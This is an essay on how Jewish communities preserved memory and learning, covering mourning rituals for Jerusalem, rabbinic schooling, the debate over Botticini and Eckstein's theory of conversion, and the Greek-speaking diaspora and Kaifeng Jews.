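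### The ninth of Av

In midsummer, Jews fast for a night and a day on *Tisha B'Av*, the ninth of the month of Av, to mourn both Temples. They do not wash or wear leather shoes, and they sit on the floor or on low seats to hear Lamentations, a biblical book of poems about the Babylonian conquest of Jerusalem. The book of Zechariah already mentions a summer fast for the First Temple. According to the Mishnah, five disasters happened on the ninth: God condemned the Israelites to die in the wilderness, both Temples were destroyed, Betar fell, and the Romans ploughed up Jerusalem.

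The recorded dates for the burning of the two Temples do not really match. One book of the Bible puts the burning of the First Temple on the seventh of Av and another puts it on the tenth, while Josephus gives the tenth for the Second. The Talmud reconciles the biblical dates by explaining that the Babylonians entered on the seventh, lit the fire late on the ninth and let it burn through the tenth. Jewish tradition also shifted the dates of later events towards the ninth. Abarbanel, one of the exiles of 1492, wrote that the Jews' time in Spain ran out on the ninth of Av, but the royal deadline was 31 July, which was the seventh.

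From late antiquity on, poets wrote elegies to accompany Lamentations. Eleazar Kallir, who probably lived in the land of Israel in the early seventh century, wrote many of them, and Judah Halevi, in twelfth-century Spain, addressed one to Zion as if to a person he loved. Other elegies mourned events elsewhere, such as the crusaders' massacres of Jews in the Rhineland in the spring and early summer of 1096. The poet Kalonymus ben Judah wrote that these dead deserved as much mourning as the Temple, but that nobody could add another day of mourning to the calendar, so he would weep for them on the ninth of Av.

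The Day of Atonement also included mourning for the Temple. The prayer leader recites what the high priest used to do that day, and the congregation bows where the crowd in the Temple bowed. Michael Swartz, in the volume edited by Boustan and colleagues, treats this recital as a ritual in its own right that interprets the Temple ritual by putting it into words.

### Weddings and walls

According to the Talmud (Bava Batra 60b), many Jews who wanted to mourn constantly after the Temple's destruction gave up meat and wine, because priests had offered both on the altar. Rabbi Joshua, who had lamented the ruins, asked whether they would also give up bread, since priests had offered grain too. They said they could live on fruit. He reminded them that first fruits had been brought to the Temple, and then that priests had poured water on the altar, and they had no answer.

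Rabbi Joshua told people mourning the Temple that they could not avoid mourning altogether, but that they could not mourn too much either, because rabbis should not impose a rule that most people cannot bear. He recommended small omissions instead. A man should plaster his house but leave a small patch bare, which a later rabbi set at about half a metre square, opposite the door. He should prepare a full meal but leave out one small dish, and a woman should put on her jewellery but leave off one piece. The Talmud cites Psalm 137, "If I forget you, Jerusalem, let my right hand wither", and mentions the custom of putting ashes on a bridegroom's head.

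The broken glass at weddings has a less certain connection with Jerusalem. In the Talmud, a father thinks the rabbis at his son's wedding are too cheerful, so he smashes an expensive cup in front of them. Nobody mentions the Temple. Ashkenazi scholars of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries cited this story to explain the custom, which was by then regular, and the connection with Jerusalem seems to appear first in the fourteenth century. Jacob Lauterbach, an American scholar, argued in 1925 that people originally broke the glass to frighten off demons. If he was right, Jews kept the custom but gave it a more respectable reason.

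| Custom | Earliest good evidence |
|---|---|
| Facing Jerusalem in prayer | Hebrew Bible; detailed rule in the 3rd century |
| Palm branches for seven days everywhere | Mishnah, c. 200, attributed to Yohanan ben Zakkai |
| Fast on the ninth of Av for both Temples | Mishnah, c. 200 |
| Unplastered patch of wall | Rabbinic works of the 3rd century |
| "Next year in the land of Israel" | About the 9th or 10th century |
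| Memorial prayer for martyrs | Rhineland, c. 1100 |
| Broken glass as a regular wedding custom | 12th–13th centuries |
| Broken glass as mourning for Jerusalem | 14th century |
| "Next year in Jerusalem" at the seder | Early 15th century |

### Memory without historians

Yerushalmi wrote *Zakhor* to explain why a people so concerned with the past produced so few historians. By his count, the verb "remember" appears 169 times in the Hebrew Bible, but God never tells Israel to become "a nation of historians". Yerushalmi argued that memory passed mainly through "ritual and recital". In the Posen Library's extracts from *Zakhor*, he adds that this memory was "drastically selective" and depended on shared belief and on institutions that worked together.

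Yerushalmi's best evidence comes from the Middle Ages. Jews who lived through the massacres of 1096, or soon after, wrote chronicles about them in Hebrew. Some victims had killed their own children to save them from baptism, and the chroniclers compared these parents to Abraham, who bound his son Isaac on an altar. Yerushalmi points out that later generations forgot the chronicles but remembered the persecutions through law and liturgy.

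He also argued that Jews understood new disasters as repetitions of old ones, and the history of one fast supports him. In 1171 the count of Blois, in France, had about thirty Jews burned on a false charge of murder. Hillel ben Yaaqov of Bonn wrote a penitential poem about them, *Emunei Shlumei Yisrael*, and tradition credits the leading French rabbi, Jacob Tam, with making the date, 20 Sivan, a fast. Cossack rebels killed thousands of Jews in Poland and Ukraine in 1648–49, and in 1650 Polish Jewish leaders chose the same date to mourn them. Yom-Tov Lipmann Heller, the rabbi of Kraków, at first selected poems about earlier persecutions for the service. He saw no need for new ones, because he regarded what had happened to the ancestors and what had now happened to their descendants as the same.

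The historian Amos Funkenstein thought this account was incomplete. In *Collective Memory and Historical Consciousness*, he agreed that medieval Jews wrote little history, but pointed out that Christians also wrote little before the eleventh century. Histories were mostly about rulers, and Jews had no rulers of their own. He also thought that Yerushalmi exaggerated how often Jews treated one event as the pattern for another, and that Christians did it far more because they read the Old Testament as a forecast of the New. *To Explain the First Crusade, Jews and Christians Turned to the Bible* compares Jewish and Christian accounts of 1096 and shows that both sides had this habit.

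Funkenstein mainly argued that historical awareness existed in Jewish law. Jurists asked when and where an authority had lived, what the coins in an old text were worth, and which opinions had been rejected. Medieval French and German scholars ruled that the gentiles of their own time were not the idolaters of the Talmud. David Myers objected in *Remembering Zakhor* that a sixteenth-century rabbi could quote a thirteenth-century one without any sense that the world had changed, and he asked why a list of favourite precedents should count as anything more than collective memory.

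Myers is right about quotation, but some rulings show a sense of change. The geonim, for example, made a new rule on dead men's debts once most Jews in Iraq had moved into trade. Few people studied such rulings, while almost everyone heard Lamentations, so Yerushalmi's account still better describes what ordinary Jews knew of their past.

Yerushalmi's account is weaker on why Jews in the diaspora wrote so little history. Heil (2007), in *Beyond 'History and Memory'*, argues that many works have been lost, although he doubts that anyone wrote a comprehensive chronicle. The list in Posen Library's *Early Medieval History and Travel Writing* includes a letter on the capture of Jerusalem, a report of messianic trouble in Baghdad and an account of a raid on Aden. In *Jewish Memory between Exile and History*, Amnon Raz-Krakotzkin accepts much of Yerushalmi's contrast between traditional and modern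 attitudes to the past, but thinks Yerushalmi gave too much weight to divine providence and too little to exile, the condition the prayers described.

### Deuteronomy as a memory course

The German Egyptologist Jan Assmann looked for the origin of these methods in the Bible. In *Das kulturelle Gedächtnis* (*Cultural Memory*, 1992), he read Deuteronomy as a manual of memory techniques. Moses speaks to people about to enter the promised land, forty years after the escape from Egypt. Those who witnessed the escape are dying. Their children will soon have houses and vineyards and no reason to think about slavery or the desert, so memory of the desert will need artificial support.

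Assmann counted eight aids to memory in Deuteronomy. The Israelites must take the words to heart, and teach them to their children and discuss them at home and on the road. They must wear them on the hand and forehead, write them on their doorposts, and inscribe them on plastered stones at the border. They must keep three pilgrimage festivals, learn a song that will serve as testimony against them if they forget, and preserve the text unchanged and read it publicly every seventh year. He concluded that people who had learned to remember Egypt while living in Israel could remember Israel while living in Babylon.

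Assmann's account explains well why so much of the system travelled, because only the festivals and the stones required a particular place. But he treats as one plan a book that most biblical scholars think grew in stages, and it is unclear how many people followed its instructions before the Babylonian exile. The oldest surviving parchments of the kind Jews wear on the arm and forehead come from Qumran and date from several centuries after the exile.

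### What repetition kept and what it changed

Ritual preserved a few ideas about Jerusalem very well. A Jew who had never seen a map knew which way the city lay and that his ancestors had lived there, and he believed that God would bring their descendants back. He had learned this by listening in the company of others, at meals and during fasts. Because the same words were repeated every day or every year, a careless generation would have had to miss them many times to forget them.

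Ritual was much less good at preserving the causes of the exile. In the additional prayer on festivals, Jews say, "Because of our sins we were exiled from our land." The prayer does not mention Roman taxes, Jewish factions or Vespasian's need for a victory. But its explanation was useful because people who believed they had lost the land through sin could hope to regain it through repentance, whatever the balance of power. Jews came to remember Jerusalem as a ruin to which they would return, although other people lived there throughout.

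These observances also tended to leave out individuals. My Jewish Learning's *Collective Memory* notes that neither Passover nor the weeks before the ninth of Av has a place for heroes, and Moses is almost absent from the Haggadah. The Rhineland was an exception, as Jews there began to pray for the dead by name. Sefaria's *Yizkor* dates the text of this memorial prayer to about 1100. The prayer has one paragraph for a named relative and another for martyrs, listing how they died.

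Small communities kept their own anniversaries. The Jews of Břeclav, in Moravia, had a penitential service about their survival on 23 January 1698. The Seforim Blog's *Piyyut on the Survival of the Jews of Breclav (Lundenburg)* suggests that they first received it as a prayer book insert. A prayer book printed in Avignon in 1766 has additions for five local festivals. The Open Siddur Project's *Poetic Additions for 29 Sivan, a barely-avoided blood-libel pogrom in Cavaillon (1713)* describes one that celebrates Cavaillon's escape from a massacre. Such days depended on one community and its prayer book. QOSHE's *From Blois to Beha’alotcha* (2026) notes that even the fast of 20 Sivan, which Jews observed across Poland, is no longer common.

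Ashkenazi Jews once followed the Temple recital on the Day of Atonement with many elegies, including some for the victims of Blois and the Crusades. Levine, in *Eleh Ezkerah*, reports that only one remains, a medieval poem about ten rabbis whom a Roman ruler executes to punish the sale of Joseph by his ten brothers. Rome probably executed Akiva and some of the others, but the ten could not have died together, because some lived about two generations apart.

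## How children were taught, and what the schooling cost

Children could learn the Passover questions or the grace after meals by listening, but reading a Torah scroll took years of teaching. The rabbis made this teaching the father's duty. The Talmud's list of what a man owes his son, translated in Hadran's *Kiddushin 29*, says he must circumcise him, redeem him from a priest if he is the firstborn, teach him Torah, find him a wife and teach him a trade. Some rabbis added that he must teach him to swim.

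If a father neglected the teaching, the son had to study by himself as an adult. When a father and son both needed to study, the father came first, although Rabbi Judah gave priority to a bright son who remembered what he learned. One Babylonian scholar sent his son Jacob to study with the famous teacher Abaye. When Jacob returned, his father found that he was not very sharp and told him to stay at home so that the father could go instead. This suggests that even a scholar's family could not always spare two men at once.

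A father had to teach his son at least scripture. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *How Should a Father Teach His Son Torah?*, one opinion was that he need not teach him Mishnah. The Spanish scholar Meir Halevi Abulafia thought this exemption applied only to men of very limited means, and the *Shulhan Arukh* followed him.

### A school in every town

The Talmud's history of schooling, in Sefaria's *Bava Batra 21a*, begins with boys learning from their fathers, which left fatherless boys untaught. The sages appointed teachers in Jerusalem, but a fatherless boy had nobody to take him there. They then appointed teachers in each district, who took pupils at sixteen or seventeen, but pupils that age walked out when a teacher got angry with them. Finally, Joshua ben Gamla ordered every town to have teachers and to admit boys at six or seven. Rav, a third-century rabbi, said that without Joshua,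 Israel would have forgotten the Torah.

Joshua ben Gamla was high priest shortly before the revolt of 66. His friend Josephus wrote about him but never mentioned schools, and the Palestinian Talmud credits the schools to a sage who lived more than a century earlier. The story is therefore weak evidence of schooling in the 60s, but better evidence of what rabbis wanted in the third and fourth centuries. The practical rules that follow it seem to come from people who knew real classrooms.

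Rava set the limit at 25 pupils per teacher. A town with 40 pupils had to help pay for an assistant, and a town with 50 needed two teachers. Nobody was to send a child to school in another town, or across a river without a proper bridge. Rav told one teacher to refuse children under six but to stuff older ones with Torah "like an ox". He also told him to hit pupils only with a sandal strap, and to let a boy who would not read sit with those who did. Neighbours who shared a courtyard could stop a man from opening a weaving shop there, but not a Torah school.

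Rava also preferred a teacher who covered a lot carelessly to one who covered a little accurately, because he thought mistakes would correct themselves. Rav Dimi replied that a mistake stays once a child has learned it. He gave the example of King David's general Joab, who killed only the men of Edom because his teacher had taught him to read "males" instead of "memory" in a verse about wiping out the memory of an enemy. The two Hebrew words have the same consonants.

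Most boys who went to school probably went no further than scripture. In a rabbinic saying, a thousand people start scripture, a hundred go on to Mishnah, ten go on to Talmud, and one becomes fit to give rulings. Those who continued went to the study house, where men worked through the law aloud, arguing with a teacher and with each other. The Babylonian academies held two month-long assemblies a year, around March and August, when farmers had less to do.

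### Ten men

Full public prayer requires a *minyan*, a quorum of ten Jews, traditionally men over thirteen. The Mishnah lists what fewer than ten may not do, including reading the Torah in public and saying the priestly blessing. The Talmud derives the number from the Book of Numbers, where God uses the word "congregation" for the ten spies who brought back a discouraging report.

On the Sabbath a Jew may walk only about a kilometre beyond the edge of his town, so the ten men needed for a service had to live close together. With their families they would number at least thirty people. If there were only ten men, one man's illness could stop the service. Rabbi Eliezer once arrived at a synagogue, found nine men including himself, and freed his slave to make the tenth. If a town has exactly ten men, Karo's code lets it require any man who wants to be away for the autumn holy days to stay or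 hire a replacement.

A Jew living alone could say the Amidah, but the public reading of the Torah from a scroll required ten men. This was a strong reason to live near other Jews, and those who did could share the cost of a teacher. But a village that shrank from eleven men to nine lost its public worship all at once, which gave the remaining families a good reason to move.

### What women passed on

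The Talmud exempted women from studying Torah and from teaching it. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Talmud Torah* explains that the argument depends on a verse in which the same Hebrew letters can mean "you shall teach" or "you shall study". The rabbis concluded that only people who had to study had to teach. The verse also refers to "your sons", which they took to exclude daughters. One early rabbi, Ben Azzai, thought a father should teach his daughter Torah anyway, but another, Eliezer, strongly disapproved.

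The Mishnah holds women to nearly all the Torah's prohibitions. A girl therefore had to know which foods were forbidden, how to remove the blood from meat, what counted as work on the Sabbath, and when a wife must keep apart from her husband. She learned this mostly from her mother. The historian Haym Soloveitchik calls such knowledge mimetic, meaning that people acquire it by watching and copying others. Boys grew up with it too, and knew a good deal about being Jewish before they met a teacher.

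A few women taught in schools. In one dispute that reached Maimonides, an Egyptian husband wanted his wife to stop teaching boys scripture. Historians who judge Jewish education by its schools are likely to underestimate what women passed on, because most of it needed no fees or books and so left few records.

### The argument of *The Chosen Few*

In *The Chosen Few* (2012), the economists Botticini and Eckstein argue that boys' schooling determined how many Jews there were and how they earned a living. By their estimate, there were between 5 and 5.5 million Jews soon after the year 1, but only 1 to 1.2 million some six hundred years later. They attribute about half of the fall to war and a general decline in population, and the rest mainly to voluntary conversion, usually to Christianity, by families who found the demands of rabbinic Judaism too expensive.

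According to Botticini and Eckstein, nearly all Jews at the time were farmers, and being able to read did not help a farmer grow more grain. Their 2007 article *Farmers to Merchants* reports that a farm worker in Roman Palestine earned 24 to 48 denarii a month, while bread for a family of four cost 10 to 20. A book cost about 200, or at least four months' wages. Sending a boy to school also meant losing the wages he could have earned. In Egypt, boys could make a little over 2 denarii a month on a farm, which would buy up to half a family's bread.

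No other religion of the period required fathers to educate their sons. A Jew who became a Christian could keep his belief in one God and his respect for the Hebrew scriptures without paying for a school. Staying Jewish without schooling a son was unpleasant, because the rabbis despised the *ammei ha'aretz*, a term they increasingly used for men who did not teach their children Torah.

In the economists' model, a Jewish father's satisfaction is log *c* + *x*(*e* + 1)*s* − *ε*, where *c* is what the family consumes, *x* is its attachment to Judaism, *e* is the father's own schooling and *s* is his son's. The neighbours' contempt, *ε*, applies only if the son has no schooling. A convert's satisfaction is log *c* − *πx*, where *πx* is the pain of leaving. Because consumption enters as a logarithm, the same school fee lowers a poor family's satisfaction more than a rich family's. A father who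 went to school himself gets more satisfaction from his son's schooling, so educated fathers tend to have educated sons.

The following example uses invented numbers, all in measures of grain, and simple sums in place of the logarithm. An unschooled family loses 5 measures through contempt. Leaving Judaism brings a loss equal to half of what a schooled son would be worth to the father.

| Family | Value of a schooled son | Cost of school | Stay and school him | Stay without schooling | Leave |
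|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devout, school nearby | 30 | 20 | **+10** | −5 | −15 |
| Lukewarm, school nearby | 8 | 20 | −12 | −5 | **−4** |
| Devout, very poor | 30 | 40 | −10 | **−5** | −15 |

The first family sends its son to school, the second leaves Judaism, and the third stays, leaves its son unschooled and puts up with the contempt. If the contempt rises from 5 to 16, the third family pays for school, because the resulting payoff of −10 is now the best available to it. But if a bad harvest then raises its cost of schooling to 50, its best choice is to leave. Rabbis who shamed the unschooled would therefore have led some families to educate their sons and others to leave Judaism.

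In a town where a literate son brings in an extra 30, even the lukewarm family gains more by schooling him and remaining Jewish (8 − 20 + 30 = +18) than by converting and schooling him as a Christian or Muslim (+6). The model therefore predicts that Judaism will slowly shrink among farmers and hold steady among merchants.

### When reading began to pay

The economists argue that this happened under the Islamic caliphates. The Abbasid dynasty founded Baghdad in 762, and within a century or so the city had more than half a million people. Botticini and Eckstein write that almost all the Jews of Iraq and Persia, nearly three-quarters of the world's Jews, left farming for crafts, trade, moneylending and medicine between 750 and 900. They could read and write letters and contracts, and their courts and responsa helped merchants enforce agreements in distant cities. Few of them converted after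 leaving farming.

There is good evidence that schooling was widespread by this time. Teachers and fees come up constantly in family budgets and letters from the Cairo Geniza, including some from humble households and small towns. Householders also paid a tax to fund teaching for orphans and the poor.

The economists reject the usual explanation that Jews moved to towns because rulers stopped them from owning land, since Jews could own land under Rome, Persia and the caliphs. Jews also kept their ritual laws as farmers for centuries, and the Samaritans, whose rules were at least as strict, remained farmers. This is evidence against the German sociologist Max Weber's view that Jews moved to towns because those laws were too hard to keep in the countryside. The economists also cite what happened after the Mongols destroyed Baghdad in 1258 and reduced Iraq and Persia to farming and herding.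 The number of Jews there fell sharply, partly, they argue, because reading no longer helped people earn a living and many converted to Islam.

### How many Jews were there?

No ancient census of the Jews survives. The economists' article cites modern estimates of 2 million to 8 million for the first century and uses 4.5–5 million, half a million below the book's figure. It puts the Jewish population of Egypt at about a million, the number Philo gave in the first century without explaining how he arrived at it.

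Toch, in *Jewish Demographics and Economics at the Onset of the European Middle Ages*, says that estimates of millions of Jews in ancient southern Europe and Byzantium "do not stand up to scrutiny". Archaeological evidence for Jews in the Balkans, Greece and Asia Minor comes from about a hundred sites, which is considerable but does not suggest a vast population. The economists' figure for Palestine, 2.5 million Jews and Samaritans in the year 65, also has problems. In 1979 the Israeli archaeologist Magen Broshi calculated, from the grain the country could grow, that it never held more than about a million people of all religions.

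The size of the starting population matters because the economists estimate conversions by subtraction. They take the total fall in the Jewish population, subtract deaths and the general decline, and attribute the rest to conversion. In Palestine, this leaves 1–1.3 million people. If Broshi was right, the starting figure is too high by more than that. The death tolls for the two revolts, 600,000 and 500,000, would also be much too high, so the true remainder would be very uncertain.

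The economists reply that their figures are ranges and that scholars agree on the trend. They are right about the trend, and Toch also writes of an "unmistakable demographic decline" among Jews around the Mediterranean. But he dates the worst of the crisis in southern Europe to the sixth to eighth centuries and thinks it hit townspeople hardest, Jews included, so the loss of boys' farm labor to schooling would explain little of it.

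### Did the schools drive people out?

A schooling rule could have pushed people out only where somebody enforced it, and the rabbis probably did not lead most Jews until the seventh century or later. Catherine Hezser, who wrote the standard study of literacy in Roman Palestine, concluded that Jews there were probably no more literate than other people in the empire, and perhaps less so. The economists cite her for the illiteracy of farmers at the start of the period they describe. But their argument also requires literacy to rise a great deal from about 200, and she is much more sceptical about that.

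Botticini and Eckstein cite three kinds of evidence for the rise in schooling. The Talmud contains rulings on practical matters such as whether childless residents had to help pay the teacher. Most of the village synagogues of Palestine date from the third to fifth centuries, and according to the Talmud children learned to read in them. The growth of the Babylonian academies suggests that more boys could read. This evidence shows that many places had teachers, but not that most boys went to them, since a village could build a synagogue with one rich donor and hold services with a handful of readers.

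As evidence for the conversions, they point out that before 325 Christianity spread furthest where many Jews lived, and that Christian writers described Jewish converts as mostly poor and uneducated. Roman emperors made laws to protect Jews who converted, and one banned conversion for economic motives. This evidence shows that some Jews converted, but not how many. Early missionaries often started in synagogues, so Christianity could have spread furthest in these areas even if most converts were pagans.

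Egypt is also hard to explain this way. By the economists' figures, its Jewish population fell from about a million to a few thousand, a steeper fall than almost anywhere else. Most Egyptian Jews spoke Greek, and Egypt had no rabbinic academy. The economists interpret this as weak attachment to Judaism, but people who took little notice of the rabbis would hardly have left Judaism to escape the rabbis' school fees. In Babylonia, where the rabbis were strongest, the number of Jews fell much less. The model is difficult to test because it can explain either heavy or light losses by how attached people were to Judaism, which nobody can measure.

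In a review of *The Chosen Few*, Facchini argues that the Jews of Rome and Alexandria presumably worked in urban trades even before 70 CE, and that Christianity grew first in the great cities. She finds the book's theory of conversion attractive but thinks it needs more evidence. She also says the book lacks a comparison with Christian minorities under Islam, some of whom did similar work. She doubts that an ancient peasant would have weighed costs as the model assumes.

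Conversion could have been gradual enough to go unnoticed, so the lack of any report of mass conversion does not rule it out. If war and general decline had caused only half of the fall, about 3.2 million Jews would have remained. Reducing them to 1.1 million over 24 generations would have required only a little over 4 per cent of families to leave Judaism in each generation. A slightly lower birth rate or marriage into Christian families would also have had the same effect. The economists rule out a lower birth rate because the Talmud never mentions parents having fewer children to save on schooling, but that omission cannot exclude a change this small.

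Scholars also dispute the move to the cities. Encyclopaedias tend to assume it, though the Encyclopedia Judaica acknowledges that firm evidence is lacking. New Historian (2015) reports the historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman's view that most Jews in Iraq may well have kept farming. He argues that farmers are missing from the record because the surviving letters are mostly legal and commercial. The opening chapter of his later book on the subject, written as Phillip Lieberman, traces how the older view arose (Lieberman 2022, *The Field of History and the Fields of Iraq*). According to the Primo Levi Center's *The Fate of the Jews in the Early Islamic Near East*, he concludes that these rural Jews gradually assimilated to Islamic society, while a small elite of merchants and communal leaders moved west.

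If Lieberman is right, the economists are wrong about what became of most Jewish farmers in Iraq but partly right about who stayed Jewish. Their claim that the cost of schooling caused about half of the decline is unproven, and probably unprovable because the figures are so poor. It is much safer to say that schooling was expensive for poor people, and that over the centuries many Jews had descendants who were not Jews. The Jews who remained descended disproportionately from families or communities that had paid for teachers.

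### A few dozen families

Toch estimates that at most a few dozen Jewish families migrated to Germany in the ninth century, and perhaps a few hundred in the tenth. In less than a century, the communities of Speyer, Worms and Mainz were producing some of the most important scholarship in the Jewish world.

Soloveitchik proposes that the founders of this scholarship came from Babylonia, citing their excellent command of Babylonian Aramaic and their lack of interest in the Palestinian Talmud. Toch is wary of inferring people's origins from their culture. He asks whether a culture needs a large population to carry it, or whether a few families with their own traditions could have been enough. If a few families were enough, the Jews of the Rhineland would have been rabbinic from the start, and rabbis would never have had to win them over.

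A few families were quite plausibly enough to bring the culture to Germany, since a family that owned books and could read them could teach its neighbours' sons as well as its own. Producing those books took many more people. The academies behind the Babylonian Talmud depended on donations and students from a Jewish population of perhaps several hundred thousand. The scholars of Mainz also needed more than their own family traditions. They collected texts and corresponded with scholars elsewhere, and Gershom's pupils came from other towns.

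## What happened to communities cut off from rabbinic texts

The scholars of Mainz could write in Hebrew to Jews hundreds of kilometres away for books or advice, but some communities lived too far from other Jews or did not know Hebrew. The Greek-speaking Jews of the Roman west, the Jews of Kaifeng in China and the Beta Israel of Ethiopia each lacked a different part of the rabbinic system. None of these communities should have lasted long if Jews needed the Talmud to remain Jews.

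### The Greek-speaking west

Edrei and Mendels argue in *Why Did Paul Succeed Where the Rabbis Failed?* that language split the diaspora in two in the centuries after 70. The rabbis taught in Hebrew and Aramaic, mostly by word of mouth. Jews farther west spoke Greek or Latin and heard the Bible read in Greek, and nobody translated the oral law for them. In The Jerusalem Post's *Lack of 2nd Temple period rabbinic control may have caused assimilation*, Mendels defines the western diaspora as the Jews of Greek-speaking Egypt, Libya, Cyprus, Turkey and Greece, and all those from there to Provence and Spain. In their earlier article, *A split Jewish diaspora* (2007), Edrei and Mendels write that the rabbis lost "half of their constituency", but this can only be a guess because there are no reliable figures for the Jewish population.

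Much of the evidence concerns who is missing from rabbinic literature. Almost all of the roughly 120 known sages from the time of the Mishnah lived in the land of Israel, and only two have a connection with Rome. One, Todos, left only a ruling about eating lamb at Passover and a sermon, and scholars' guesses about when he lived span two hundred years. The other, Matya ben Heresh, supposedly went to Rome to found an academy, but no teaching from it survives. Sages from Yavneh also sailed to Rome on political business. The Mishnah records a question that pagans asked them there (why does God not abolish idols?) but none from the city's Jews.

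The signal fires described in the Mishnah ran only east. When the sages debated which tithe Jews just across the Jordan owed in the sabbatical year, they compared those Jews with the Jews of Egypt and Babylonia and never mentioned Rome or Asia Minor. The tithe debate fits the theory a little awkwardly, since Mendels puts Greek-speaking Egypt in the west.

The inscriptions are better evidence because rabbis did not write them. Archaeologists have found about a hundred synagogue inscriptions in the western diaspora, all in Greek. Some Greek inscriptions in the land of Israel translate a Hebrew formula asking that a donor "be remembered for good", but the western ones do not. A fourth-century inscription from Sicily suggests that Jews there did not follow the rabbis' calendar.

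Edrei and Mendels think the rabbis avoided translation on purpose. They cite a saying of Judah bar Shalom, a fourth-century rabbi, in which Moses asks for the Mishnah in writing. God refuses because other nations will translate the Torah into Greek and claim to be Israel. He says that only those who possess his "mysteries" are his children. Christians had by then taken over the Greek Bible, so the worry had a basis. But the saying dates from some three centuries after the supposed split began, and it may be a later rabbi's explanation for an old habit of teaching aloud.

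The new Passover recital and the fixed daily prayers were also in Hebrew. A family in Corinth could eat unleavened bread and sing psalms, but it probably had no Haggadah. Edrei and Mendels concede that a Greek speaker could have discussed the "wandering Aramean" passage in his own language, since the Mishnah requires a discussion rather than set words.

The dates don't fit their argument about Paul. He wrote his letters in Greek in the 50s, before the Temple fell and about a century and a half before Judah the Patriarch edited the Mishnah. The lack of a Greek Mishnah therefore cannot explain his success, though it could have helped the Christians who came after him.

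Fergus Millar (2011), in *A Rural Jewish Community in Late Roman Mesopotamia*, questioned the split. The Jews in his title were Roman subjects in a region where many people spoke Syriac, a form of Aramaic. They could presumably have understood a rabbi from Galilee or Babylonia, so they do not fit a simple division between a Greek-speaking Roman world and an Aramaic-speaking east. Edrei and Mendels rejected his criticism entirely the next year in *A Split Diaspora Again*. They argued that he had presented no evidence that Greek- or Latin-speaking Jews created or possessed rabbinic works, and that he himself accepted an eastern and a western diaspora with a mixed zone in between. They have a good point about the missing texts, but a mixed zone is a larger concession than their tone suggests, because rabbinic ideas could have travelled west through it.

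The Jewish catacombs of Rome contained about six hundred epitaphs, which mention priests, teachers, students and many kinds of synagogue officer, but no rabbis. Lacerenza, in *Rabbis in Southern Italian Jewish Inscriptions from Late Antiquity*, nevertheless assumes that Rome and Palestine were in contact. One wealthy Roman Jew's epitaph calls him a "student of the sages", a Greek version of a Hebrew title. At Venosa, in southern Italy, a sixth-century Latin epitaph describes two "apostles" and two rabbis reciting laments for a girl of fourteen. "Rabbi" could be just a polite form of address, so these epitaphs do not prove that anyone there had studied the Mishnah. Lacerenza finds that the title came to mean a rabbi in the usual sense only gradually, between the fifth century and the ninth.

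Egypt is a better test of the language explanation, because most documents of Jewish life there in late antiquity are in Hebrew or Aramaic. Piotrkowski (2026), in *Rabbinization in Egypt?*, searched them for rabbinic influence and found very little. No papyrus contains a rabbinic text. In one fifth- or sixth-century letter, a lender called Lazar signs himself the "servant", "dust" and "student" of the man who owes him money. A rabbi's pupil might write this way, but Lazar is charging interest, which Jewish law forbids between Jews.

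Piotrkowski also cites a document from 291, in which Jews bought a woman and her two children out of slavery for about six times the usual price of an adult slave. The Mishnah forbids paying more than the market price for captives, but the money freed three people, so they overpaid by less than he implies. Still, if Jews who wrote Hebrew and Aramaic did not live by rabbinic law, a Greek translation would hardly have been enough to persuade the rest to follow it.

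Jews in Asia Minor did without rabbis for even longer. In *Rabbinization and Diversity*, an EAJS conference report, Seth Schwartz finds few signs of rabbinic influence there before about 750. Yet Jewish life there became more organised between 410 and 700. Jews in different towns came to share names and symbols, and they had synagogues and communal officials.

Edrei and Mendels believe that many western Jews became Christians, and that others remained "biblical Jews" until rabbinic learning reached them in the early Middle Ages. Jewish communities may also have shrunk for other reasons. Jews in Egypt, Libya and Cyprus rebelled in 115–117, and Roman troops destroyed many of their communities. From the fourth century, emperors favoured Christianity and restricted Jews by law. Even in Galilee, where Jews understood the rabbis' language, the rabbis had little influence over them. The language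 barrier therefore explains why the west contributed almost nothing to the Talmud much better than it explains why many western Jews stopped being Jews.

### Kaifeng

The Jews of Kaifeng, a former Chinese capital near the Yellow River, probably descended from Persian-speaking merchants. The community built a synagogue in 1163. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, it was restored in 1279 and rebuilt in 1653 after a flood. The community owned Torah scrolls, Hebrew prayer books and a Passover Haggadah. No Talmud from Kaifeng survives, but the prayers are rabbinic, so the founders evidently came from a rabbinic community.

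In 1461, Kaifeng's Jews still had contact with other Jews in China, and those in the port of Ningbo supplied them with new scrolls after a flood. By 1605 the community was so isolated that one of its members, Ai Tian, visited the Jesuit Matteo Ricci in Beijing believing he was a fellow Jew. Ai mistook a picture of Mary and the infant Jesus for Rebecca and one of her sons. When the flood of 1642 wrecked the synagogue, nobody sent scrolls. The community pieced one together from the damaged remains and restored or copied twelve more, so it still had competent scribes.

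According to the blog post *The Death of the Last Kaifeng Rabbi* (2025), the Kaifeng Jews' register of their dead lists at least ten to twenty men in each generation whom the community regarded as rabbis. The last Jesuit to visit, in 1723, found boys learning to read and write Hebrew. The emperor then expelled missionaries from the provinces, and no outsider described the community again for more than a century.

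The next visitors were two Chinese Christians sent by missionaries in Shanghai in 1850 and 1851. *1842*, part of an online chronicle of the community, summarises their report. They found seven clans with about 200 people. A few families, mostly women, lived and dried cabbages in the synagogue grounds. People had sold bricks and tiles from the building to buy food. The rabbi had died about fifty years before, and nobody could read Hebrew.

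His death is hard to date. The visitors' figure puts it at about 1800. W. A. P. Martin, an American missionary who came in 1866, met a man described as the last rabbi's son and understood that the rabbi had died thirty or forty years earlier, between 1826 and 1836. The historian Michael Pollak thinks Martin was speaking to a grandson and that the rabbi had died sixty years earlier, in about 1806. Another common date is 1810. Sources also disagree on where he was. Posen Library's *Jews in China* places his death in "Hang-tshou", probably Hangzhou, while the blog post mentions a report that he was in "Kan-shu", perhaps the province of Gansu. The first decade of the nineteenth century seems the most likely date, because the report of 1851 is closest to the event and Martin's account, as Pollak corrects it, roughly agrees with it. Hebrew therefore went from a school subject to an unreadable script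 in three or four generations.

The community still had its scrolls after it had lost the people who could read them. *1851 August 2nd*, another part of the chronicle, describes how Jews brought one to Martin's inn and wept as they prayed for their community to recover. They had thought of displaying a scroll in the marketplace, hoping that a passing Jew could read it and teach them. Martin wrote of the rabbi that "with him perished the last vestige of their acquaintance with the sacred tongue."

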